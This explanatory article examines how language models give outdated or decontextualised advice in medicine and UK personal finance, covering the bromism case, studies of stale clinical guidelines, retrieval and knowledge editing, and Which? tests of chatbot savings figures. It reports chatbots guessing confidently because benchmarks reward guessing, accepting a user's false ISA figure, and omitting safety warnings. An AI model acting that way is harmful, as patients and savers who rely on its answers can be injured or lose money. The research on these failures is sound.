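# Grounding language models in current, applicable knowledge for medicine and finance

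## What grounding means and why ungrounded answers can harm

A language model is a program that produces text from numerical weights, which its developer sets by training it on a very large body of writing. Its parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from those weights alone. Grounding means making an answer depend on identified sources outside the weights, such as a clinical guideline, a company's accounts or a table of current interest rates. Grounding matters most in fields like medicine and finance, where facts change, the right answer varies from person to person, and a confidently worded mistake can harm someone's health or lose them money.

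*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood test showed a falsely high chloride level because the test counts bromide as chloride when there is enough of it. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

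He recovered over three weeks and could then explain what he had done. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and noticed that all the advice was about cutting sodium, so he decided to cut chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide on the internet and used it in place of salt for three months.

Nobody can now establish what ChatGPT's reply contained. The doctors had no access to the conversation log and could only narrow the model down to ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0 from the dates. The man had read in the chat that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors think this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Retellings tend to be more certain.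 Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, from August 2026, says the chatbot suggested the swap, which is more than the case report can support. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded in 2025 by pointing to its terms of service, under which the product is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

### Four different faults

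Bad advice from a chatbot can come from outdated knowledge, missing knowledge, true knowledge applied in the wrong context, or invention. Variations on the bromide story help tell these apart.

Bromide salts were a common remedy for insomnia and anxiety until the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated them between 1975 and 1989. A chatbot that recommended bromide as a sedative because old textbooks did so would be giving outdated knowledge. If its training had covered general chemistry but not toxicology, it would lack the domain knowledge to warn of the danger, however the user phrased the question. If it cited a nonexistent trial in which sodium bromide lowered blood pressure, that would be invention. Invention is usually called hallucination, but that term is broader and covers any fluent statement that is false or has no support in any source.

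As far as anyone can reconstruct it, the man's case was none of these. He took a true statement, that bromide replaces chloride for some purposes, and applied it to his diet. Eichenberger and colleagues write of "decontextualized information", and think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. The similarity that lets bromide replace chloride also explains the poisoning. According to Live Science, bromide is so close to chloride in size and charge that it passes through the chloride channels of nerve cells and disrupts normal brain activity.

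A resident physician writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a milder case of the same fault. A patient came in worried by a chatbot's dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The result was real, but the chatbot lacked the clinical context a doctor would use to interpret it.

These problems need different remedies. Outdated knowledge needs a newer source, a gap needs a specialist source, and an invented claim needs a check that some source supports it. None of these would have helped the man with the salt, because any chemistry reference would have confirmed what he read. Someone, or some part of the system, had to find out that he meant to eat the salt.

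### What the weights can and cannot show

Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding LLMs’ Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, contrasts parametric knowledge, which a model absorbs in training, with contextual knowledge, which it receives in the prompt. She points out that people looking for information need answers that match the state of the world, so plausibility is not enough. Parametric knowledge matches the world as it was before the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing.

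In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B an indirect question about whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The answer relied on outdated US workplace standards with higher, less protective thresholds. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024. They estimate that the model's training data ended around October 2023, so it could hardly have contained the new rule, but the answer included no warning that it might be out of date.

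Users can allow for this only roughly by finding out a model's cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, arranged the answers by date, and looked for the points where scores dropped. Grok-4's scores dropped in late 2024, which fits xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024, but the model itself gave November 2023 when asked. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI declared a later cutoff than the scores supported, while the model gave September 2021, two years before the measured drop. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between, so a single cutoff date can hide a long period of thin coverage.

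A model's weights also contain no record of what happened after its training cutoff. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-2, with a cutoff of September 2022, who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff, but Josh Shapiro had since replaced him. Because the model has no record of the change, there is no reason for its confidence to be lower than it would be for a fact that is still true.

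A larger experiment by Elbadry and colleagues supports this. They took 3,511 questions about posts and owners that change, such as head coaches and heads of government, and tested whether various signals could separate facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that had not. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a changed fact gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across six models, methods based on confidence, consistency and correctness scored 0.49 to 0.56. A simple classifier that they trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93.

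That second result qualifies the claim that a model cannot tell when a fact is out of date. Its activations contain some information about whether a fact is likely to be outdated, but reading it takes a purpose-built classifier, and it cannot supply the new answer. Elbadry and colleagues propose using this information to decide which answers to check against an outside source. In a simulation where a fifth of the answers could be checked, this method caught 63% of the stale facts, compared with 45% for a standard measure of uncertainty.

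A language model may fail to give a fact even when the fact predates its training cutoff. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 8,746 handovers of posts such as chief executive or head of state. In 4% to 10% of the cases where a model could produce the newer name, depending on the model, it still gave the older name a higher probability. Adding a date to the question ("As of 2024, who is…") brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of those conflicts, so the wording of a question can determine which year's answer a person gets. The study's attempts to detect these conflicts automatically mostly failed, with scores between 0.47 and 0.66.

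### Why models answer when unsure

A model can give an outdated answer with full confidence. Many invented answers come from guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, gives the best-known explanation of why models guess. The explanation has two parts.

The first concerns the initial training on text. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model has little basis for answering if the date appeared once or never in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised setting, that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training data contains no errors. A small investment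 fund's fees and one hospital's dosing protocol are plausibly facts of this kind.

The second part concerns grading. Developers tune and compare models on benchmarks, most of which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstention, which means declining to answer or referring the person elsewhere, therefore earns nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave some.

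They propose to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.75. A wrong answer then costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

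How answers are scored can reverse a ranking, or at least greatly widen a narrow lead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below applies the 3-point penalty to those results.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, 3-point penalty |
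|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. Neither model had been told about a penalty, so their negative scores are a little unfair. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, did state the penalty in the question when they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

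The same experiment shows why developers may hesitate to fix this. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would make it look worse on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. But when each error carried a 1-point penalty, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

The argument shows that the incentive to guess exists, but it does not measure how many false answers would disappear if every benchmark changed. Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive, because guessing still improves its expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. A confidence threshold would not prevent the bromide answer, because a model could be 99% sure that bromide can replace chloride and be right.

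### Ways of grounding an answer

Kalai and colleagues note that a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would be of little use to most people. Practical methods try to combine some of its reliability with a language model's ability to answer a wide range of questions.

The simplest way to ground a model is to put a document in the prompt and instruct the model to answer from it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) chooses the text automatically, by searching a collection of documents, called a corpus, and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. Live search does much the same with the web, where the material is more recent but unvetted. For figures, a system can look up the value in a database or other structured data and do any arithmetic in ordinary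 code, so the model doesn't have to recall or calculate the number. Software can also check a draft after it is written, by splitting it into separate claims, comparing each with a source, and correcting or deleting those without support.

Finally, developers can change the weights, either by training on newer text or by editing individual facts. Pęzik and colleagues warn that further training can damage what a model has already learned (catastrophic forgetting), and Augenstein cites the prohibitive cost of retraining. Strictly speaking, changing the weights is an alternative to grounding, because the new fact is stored with no source attached. It can also become outdated, as the old one did.

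### Grounding as a safety property

Having a source is a low bar for advice that people act on. A more useful standard requires every answer to support each claim a person may act on with a source that is current, authoritative and applicable to that person. Otherwise, the system must abstain.

The word "current" excludes the old lead threshold, "authoritative" excludes a stranger's forum post, however recent, and "applicable" excludes the chemistry reference in the bromide case. Which lead limit is applicable also depends on location, because a factory worker in Ohio and one in Poland fall under different rules. A system that does not know where the worker is has to ask, or give both limits and say where each applies.

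Faithfulness, factuality and completeness are easy to confuse. An answer is faithful if it contains only what the supplied sources support. It is factual if it is true, whatever the sources contain. It is complete if it includes everything the person needs to act safely.

Suppose a system answers questions using a bank's leaflet about a savings account. The leaflet gives the interest rate as 4% and allows withdrawals at any time, with a penalty of 90 days' interest. The bank has since cut the rate to 3%, so an answer of "4%" is faithful to the leaflet but false. If the model's training data is newer than the leaflet, it might instead give the correct rate, which would be unfaithful to the leaflet. This disagreement between a supplied source and the model's parametric knowledge is called a knowledge conflict, which can also occur between two supplied sources. If the system cites the leaflet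 for its answer of "3%", it also fails on citation support, which is whether the cited source backs the claim. The answer "You can withdraw your money at any time" is both true and faithful to the leaflet, but it omits the penalty, so a customer who relies on it could lose 90 days' interest.

Omissions like that one are hard to catch because a claim-by-claim check has no sentence to test. They may also account for much of the remaining risk. In October 2026, for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots. None repeated the bromide mistake, but he found a problem in what they left out. This was one writer's small test, but the ChatGPT 3.5 reply that the doctors obtained had the same defect. It listed bromide as a replacement for chloride without saying that eating bromide is dangerous.

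## Medical advice that has been reversed or updated

Medicine is a good field for measuring outdated knowledge, because the organisations that issue medical advice also publish dated revisions of it. Cochrane, for example, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the research on a single question, and updates many of them as new trials appear. In 2011 a Cochrane review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may, although the benefit may be small and doctors have to weigh it against antibiotic resistance.

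Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, turned these reviews into a test. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, convert each one into a question and a verdict. The verdict is "supported" if the reviewers' conclusion amounts to a yes, "refuted" if it amounts to a no, and "not enough information" if the research could not settle the question. The full set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 topics more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. Those 512 questions form a smaller set, MedChangeQA, whose verdicts two annotators checked by hand.

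Eight models answered the questions without access to documents. Vladika and colleagues then scored the 512 answers twice, once against the outdated verdicts and once against the latest ones. They used macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each of the three verdicts equal weight. A model that scored higher against the outdated verdicts would seem to rely on outdated knowledge. Each model's share of outdated verdicts ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek V3.

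### What guessing would score

Random guessing among the three verdicts would match the outdated one a third of the time, so those shares are less alarming than they sound. DeepSeek's 40.6% is somewhat more than chance would explain on 512 questions, but OLMo's 32.0% is not. The two scores don't settle the matter either, because neither is consistently higher.

A model's tendency to favor one verdict also affects how current it looks. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 of the 512 questions but is the latest verdict for only 160, while "supported" rose from 152 to 221. A model that tends to answer "not enough information" will therefore look outdated, and one that tends to answer "supported" will look current, regardless of what they know about medicine. The last two rows of this table show what a program would score if it gave the same verdict every time.

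| | Gave the outdated verdict | Score against outdated verdicts | Score against latest verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 |
| Always "supported" | 29.7% | 15.3 | 20.1 | +4.8 |
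| Always "not enough information" | 46.3% | 21.1 | 15.9 | −5.2 |

The two constant answers require no medical knowledge, yet they produce differences almost as large as those of the real models. The headline figures are therefore weak evidence that these models specifically remember old verdicts.

Asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a dangerous bowel disease, Mistral said yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review did reach this conclusion, but the 2023 update called for more large trials before anyone relied on it. Other wrong answers match neither the old review nor the new one. Cochrane's verdict on whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take malaria drugs where malaria is common changed from "not enough information" in 2006 to "supported" in 2019. Llama 3.3 answered "refuted". Vladika and colleagues present this answer as outdated, but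 it was wrong under both reviews.

The full set of 16,501 questions is better evidence. Averaged over five models, scores decline for questions from more recent reviews, and every yearly average after 2016 is lower than any before 2016. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain a decline that starts years earlier, though it might explain a drop at the end.

A likelier explanation is that older findings appear more often in the training data. OLMo 2's training data is public, so Vladika and colleagues could search it for the title of each review. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often, presumably because people had had longer to cite and discuss them. This is only a correlation, and a direct test would be to retrain the model with recent reviews as common as old ones and see whether its answers changed.

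Repetition seems to shape what language models learn about drugs in a similar way. According to *LABEL* (2026), general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits. The official US label has no such imbalance, but the paper reports that language models follow the general prose. If so, a patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine is more likely to get a reliable account of what it treats than of who should avoid it.

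### Changed guidelines and newer models

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible options that match neither version, and "I don't know". This design distinguishes outdated knowledge from guessing, because a model that guessed at random would pick one of the two options that match neither version twice as often as the outdated one.

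GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two invented but plausible options a combined 2.9%. Its wrong choices were therefore mostly advice that had once been correct. The wrong choices of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, were more evenly split: it chose the outdated recommendation 23.8% of the time and the other two options 16.1%. Outdated advice may attract some wrong answers because it resembles the current recommendation more closely than an invented option does, but that alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5's ratio of five to one.

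Accuracy again declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Naming an earlier year in the question does not reliably elicit that year's advice. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 what the older version of a guideline had recommended, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the current version in the same run. They also asked models to judge old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right year in fewer than 4% of cases. It can state many recommendations but can't reliably identify when each applied, which also matters to a doctor trying to understand why a patient received a certain treatment in 2016.

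Models released in 2026 still make many errors on current guidance. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on cancer staging, which describes how far a tumour has spread and helps determine the treatment. Across 1,992 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the fully correct answer 67.3% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%. Staging is difficult even when the rules stay the same, so we can't tell from these scores how many errors came from old rules. But Qwen3-4B, a small model the paper examined more closely, scored 54.5% on cases where the rules had changed in at least three successive revisions and 62.6% on most of the other cases.

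For some guidelines, the direction of an error matters more than the error rate. Patients on blood thinners have to stop taking them before an injection near the spine, because bleeding in that confined space can cause permanent nerve damage. Stopping too early raises the risk of a clot or a stroke. The American Society of Regional Anesthesia issued new rules in 2025 that depend on the drug, the dose and the patient's kidney function. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Willson, Thind and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 in March 2026 on 25 invented cases, asking when to stop and restart each drug.

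| | ChatGPT 5.3 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the 2025 guideline | 64% | 62% |
| Waiting time too short (dangerous) | 20% | 12% |
| Waiting time too long | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time given | 16% | 4% |

The two chatbots matched the guideline about equally often, but all of ChatGPT's wrong times were too short. The difference in dangerous errors, 10 answers against 6, could be due to chance. Willson and colleagues first asked each chatbot whether it was familiar with the 2025 edition, so the conversation already included the name of the right guideline. They did not check whether the wrong times came from the previous edition. They also could not easily tell whether a chatbot had searched the web or answered from its weights, and neither can an ordinary user.

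### Attaching the new guideline

The most direct remedy is to give the model the current document. On 29 March 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Within a week, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five fictional patients (*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, 2025). GPT-4's training had already ended, so its weights could not contain the new guideline.

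Each case is designed to get different advice under the WHO's 2015 and 2024 guidelines. One is a 36-year-old man with 3,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood (IU/mL) and a raised level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells. The 2015 guideline set the treatment threshold at more than 20,000 IU/mL, so he would go untreated. The 2024 guideline lowered it to more than 2,000 IU/mL for patients whose ALT is above normal. He meets both conditions, so a model that still applies the old threshold would leave him without drugs that the WHO now recommends for him.

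GPT-4 answered each case twice, first from its weights and then with the full 2024 guideline attached as a PDF. Seven physicians judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline, and agreement rose from 51% to 91% when it was attached. Every physician gave the second answer about the 36-year-old full marks on all four of the study's measures: agreement with the guideline, use of the patient's details, textual errors and clarity.

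That gain, from 51% to 91%, depends heavily on how the researchers chose the cases. They picked only cases where the guidelines differ, because a case where both give the same advice cannot show which one GPT-4 was using. But most of a working doctor's questions don't involve such a difference. Suppose the new guideline changes the answer to one question in ten, and attaching it makes no difference to the other nine. The 40-point gain then shrinks to 4 points over all the doctor's questions. A clinic should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the one reported, though it could still matter a great deal to the patients concerned.

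The sample is also tiny. Seven physicians each judged five answers in each condition, and agreement rose from 18 of the 35 judgements to 32. The physicians often disagreed with one another. In some cases, an answer based on the old guideline could still pass. For example, both guidelines recommend the drug entecavir for a patient with weak bones and poor kidney function. GPT-4 also answered first without the PDF and then with it in the same chat, so its first answer may have influenced its second.

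Vladika and colleagues tried a simpler version on their 512 questions whose verdicts had changed. They searched PubMed, a database of medical publications, and added the abstract of the first result to the prompt. GPT-4o's score against the latest verdicts rose from 31.1 to 39.8, and Qwen's from 26.0 to 42.2. No model scored above 43. The first search result is often not the review that settles the question, whereas Siepmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 the right document.

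### Getting a model to follow the document

When a document in the prompt conflicts with a model's parametric knowledge, the model may not follow the document. Developers noticed this early and tried to correct it by changing the prompt's wording.

Addlesee (2024), in *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, wrote a 600-word passage about an imaginary hospital and assembled another from financial analyses published less than ten days before the test, with 50 questions for each. The basic prompt contained the passage followed by a question. The other presented the passage as a quotation from "Jodie W. Jenkins", an invented person, with an instruction to answer according to her. The idea was that news articles use "according to" to introduce what a source said, so the phrase might steer a model towards the quoted text.

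The "Jodie" prompt helped most models. Llama-2-7b rose from 56% to 84% on the hospital questions, and Vicuna-13b-v1.5 from 46% to 70% on the financial ones. GPT-4 gained less, rising from 94% to 98% on the hospital questions and from 74% to 82% on the financial ones. With 50 questions, its hospital gain amounts to two more correct answers. To test whether the phrase "according to" was enough by itself, Addlesee kept the quotation from Jodie but asked for an answer according to Bloomberg or the health insurer UnitedHealth. Most of the benefit disappeared, and some models did worse than with the basic prompt. The benefit seems to depend on the instruction naming the source of the passage.

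In one exchange, the hospital passage said that patients would receive aspirin and could not drive because of drowsiness. With the basic prompt, Llama-2-13b added that they should wait at least 24 hours, a figure that is not in the passage. With the Jodie prompt, which was meant to stop such additions, it left the figure out. That answer was faithful to the passage, but the passage itself is doubtful, since aspirin does not normally make people drowsy. A prompt that makes a model stick more closely to its source will also make it repeat the source's mistakes. When Addlesee planted a false waiting time of three hours in the prompt, the model repeated it.

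These models are now old. Current models usually notice when a supplied document changes the advice, but they are less reliable at carrying over everything in it. For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues collected 1,709 revisions to guideline recommendations. For each revision, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for the new recommendation. GPT-5 then graded whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the revision.

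The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but only 77.9% were complete. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%. For example, an answer about the hepatitis B rule that said "treat above 2,000 IU/mL" would reflect the change but omit the ALT condition, so a reader might treat patients who do not qualify.

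Qwen3-4B fairly rarely repeated old advice outright, doing so in 5.9% of its answers. Telling the model to put the updated evidence first cut this to 4.3% and made slightly more answers clinically correct, but had no clear effect on completeness. This limits how much improvement to expect from better prompt wording. By 2026, the main fault was that models left out some of the conditions in the new advice, rather than that they kept using the old advice, as before.

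Two surgeons reviewed 300 of the answers and found 144 incomplete. They judged 61 of those clinically incorrect, but the other 83 were still consistent with the new guideline, so an incomplete answer is not necessarily dangerous. The prompts asked for a concise recommendation, which may have encouraged some omissions.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models against BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The models consistently gave better answers when the prompt contained condensed excerpts rather than the full entry on a condition. For 630 scenarios based on entries revised between December 2025 and September 2026, web search raised agreement with the new guidance by 4.6 percentage points, but the models still did far better when given the guideline itself. The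 researchers work at Google and used Gemini models both to write the scenarios and to grade the answers, though they calibrated the grading against physicians' ratings.

So a short, relevant extract works best, provided somebody has already found it. Finding it is easy for one disease and one guideline, but a service that covers all of medicine has to search a large corpus for the right passage, and the passages it finds may contradict one another.

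### Changing the weights

The alternative is to put the new advice into the model itself, so that users wouldn't have to find and attach a document. Developers have three main ways to do this.

Continued training gradually adjusts the model's weights on examples of the new advice, making the new answers more probable. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether each recommendation in current US cancer guidelines was correct. When the model's answer was no, they recorded what it would have recommended instead and how the two differed, then turned these disagreements into exercises. The most effective format, taken from medical exams, describes several patients and gives one list of possible answers for all of them, which forces the model to distinguish similar cases.

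This training raised Qwen3-4B's staging accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%, close to that of much larger commercial models, and slightly improved its score on a general test of clinical conversations, from 0.247 to 0.263. Other formats with the same medical content did less well. For example, fill-in-the-blank exercises raised staging accuracy only to 61.5% and lowered the general score to 0.237. Even the best version got more than a third of the cases wrong, and all these results concern cancer and small models.

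Knowledge editing is more targeted. The developer specifies a question and its new answer, and an algorithm calculates a small change to the model that will make it give that answer. The edit should leave unrelated answers unchanged, which researchers call locality. To correct the hepatitis B threshold, for instance, an editor would change the answer to "Above what level of viral DNA should patients receive treatment?" from 20,000 to 2,000. The edit would be of little use if the model then gave the new number but still advised against treating the 36-year-old man, and it would do harm if it also changed the advice for another liver disease.

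Researchers test for both problems. *MedKIT* (2026) rewords each updated question, checks whether the new fact appears in open-ended treatment advice, and asks about a different condition in the same group of cancers to detect side effects of the update. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that, on medical exam questions, edited models tended to memorise the new answer without being able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Editing in the reasoning behind an answer, rather than the answer alone, improved results by up to 11.3%.

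Guideline revisions are also difficult to handle because they rarely change only one fact. The WHO's 2024 revision also extended treatment to adolescents, accepted less severe liver scarring as grounds for treatment, and added options for pregnant women in places without DNA testing. *MedREK* (2025) notes that most methods for editing a model's medical knowledge handle single edits, while a real revision needs many related edits at once.

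The side effects of editing a model can outweigh the benefit. When Huang and colleagues applied two editing methods to Qwen3-4B, one raised staging accuracy to 63.8% and the other barely changed it (57.9%). Both cut the general clinical score from 0.247 to below 0.1. A hospital that updated its model this way might get better cancer staging but worse answers to almost everything else. Retrieval lowered the general score less, to between 0.177 and 0.195, and a developer can switch retrieval off without repairing the model.

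Unlearning instead tries to remove the old advice from the model. A common method trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable while also training it on material it should retain. Vladika and colleagues suggest unlearning as a possible remedy for outdated medical knowledge but do not test it. Unlearning would still need a source for the new rule, because training a model not to answer "20,000" does not teach it to answer "2,000". It could also damage related knowledge that is still correct, and it would remove information that doctors need to interpret old medical records.

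Developers who update a model by changing its weights also have to keep up with the guidelines. Huang and colleagues report that the US guideline for the most common type of lung cancer goes through four to six versions a year, so a developer would have to update and retest the model every two or three months. The tests become outdated too. In MedGUIDE, a set of guideline questions published in 2025, only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions still matched the current guideline. Qwen3-4B's score on the lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% before any update to 23.2% after the most successful training, because the answer key was based on the old advice.

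## Old and wrong figures in chatbot answers about UK savings

Many facts in personal finance are single numbers that change on a known date, so an outdated answer is easy to identify. For example, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which repays customers of failed UK financial firms, raised its limit for deposits from £85,000 to £120,000 per person on 1 December 2025.

*Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* (Jenkin, 2026) describes how a savings writer at the consumer organisation Which? put ordinary questions to the free version of ChatGPT on 10 March 2026. ChatGPT recommended a cash ISA, a savings account that pays tax-free interest, partly because the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) would cover up to £85,000, which was the old limit. When he asked directly how much protection his savings had, it gave the same figure. It gave the new limit, explained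 the change and linked to the FSCS's website only after he told it to reveal its source.

The wrong number has two plausible explanations. Jenkin blames ChatGPT's use of websites that may be out of date. OpenAI replied that its models' training data stops at a certain point, and that answers leave out later events unless the model uses tools such as web search. Readers can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right. ChatGPT needed a better way of choosing pages if it read an old one. If it answered from its weights, it needed to search, and may have done so only when asked for a source.

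Jenkin also compared ChatGPT's interest rates with that day's data from Moneyfacts, a company that tracks them.

| | ChatGPT | Moneyfacts |
|---|---|---|
| Average, instant-access account | 2.15% | 2.4% |
| Average, one-year fixed account | 3.85% | 3.79% |
| Average, one-year fixed cash ISA | 3.85% | 3.76% |
| Best, instant-access account | 4% to 4.5% | 5% |
| Best, instant-access cash ISA | up to 4.39% | 4.55% |
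| Best, one-year fixed cash ISA | 4.1% to 4.3% | 4.2% |

He counts all six as wrong, which is too strict for the last one, since its range includes the right rate. Most of the errors are small. For example, the 5% account accepted only £3,000 at that rate, so a saver who took 4.5% instead would earn £15 a year less.

Other mistakes could cost more. When Jenkin asked where to put £25,000, ChatGPT said that both Chase and Marcus paid 4.5%. Marcus actually paid 3.75%, so someone who put the whole sum there would earn £187.50 a year less than expected. Chase did pay 4.5%, but half of that was a temporary bonus. ChatGPT suggested putting £5,000 there without mentioning that the rate would later drop to 2.25%, which would cut a year's interest from £225 to £112.50. It also didn't mention that the saver had to open a current account.

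### Six tools and a false allowance

Jenkin's test covered one chatbot, and its answers varied when he repeated the question. Which? had run a broader test in September 2025, asking each of six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, answered only 28 of them, so the test produced 228 responses. Experts marked each response for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether it carried clear warnings.

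Perplexity scored highest, at 71%, followed by AI Overviews (70%), Gemini (69%), Copilot (68%), ChatGPT (64%) and Meta AI (55%). These scores measure overall quality, not the share of answers that were right. With at most 40 answers per tool, the one-point gaps between the top four mean little.

According to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, the researchers planted a mistake or garbled wording in one question in each subject area. The money question was "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The allowance, the most a person can pay into ISAs in a tax year, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing £25,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

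Outdated knowledge probably doesn't explain the error, because the allowance had been £20,000 since April 2017. ChatGPT also gave Jenkin the correct allowance six months later, when his question contained no false figure. More likely, ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure in the earlier question. A system needs to check the user's figures as well as the facts it adds to an answer, or it will miss this kind of error.

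The chatbots had web sources but sometimes used them badly. When asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies known for high fees alongside the free government service. AI Overviews relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread for advice about when to book flights. Copilot listed Which? as a source for a travel answer but didn't follow its advice.

In their replies, the companies left much of the checking to users. Google said that Gemini reminds people to double-check information and recommends professionals for sensitive topics. It also said that top web results support its AI Overviews. Microsoft said that Copilot links to its sources and that it encourages people to verify them. OpenAI recommended selecting ChatGPT's search tool and said GPT-5 was its most accurate model so far. Meta did not comment, and Perplexity's email bot said it had passed the message on.

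### Why the direction of an error matters

Suppose a saver has £115,000 in one bank and a chatbot tells her that the FSCS limit is £85,000. She concludes that £30,000 is unprotected, although the scheme covers the full £115,000. She might needlessly move £30,000 to another bank that pays half a percentage point less, which would cost her £150 a year. Taking the money out of a fixed-term account early could cost more.

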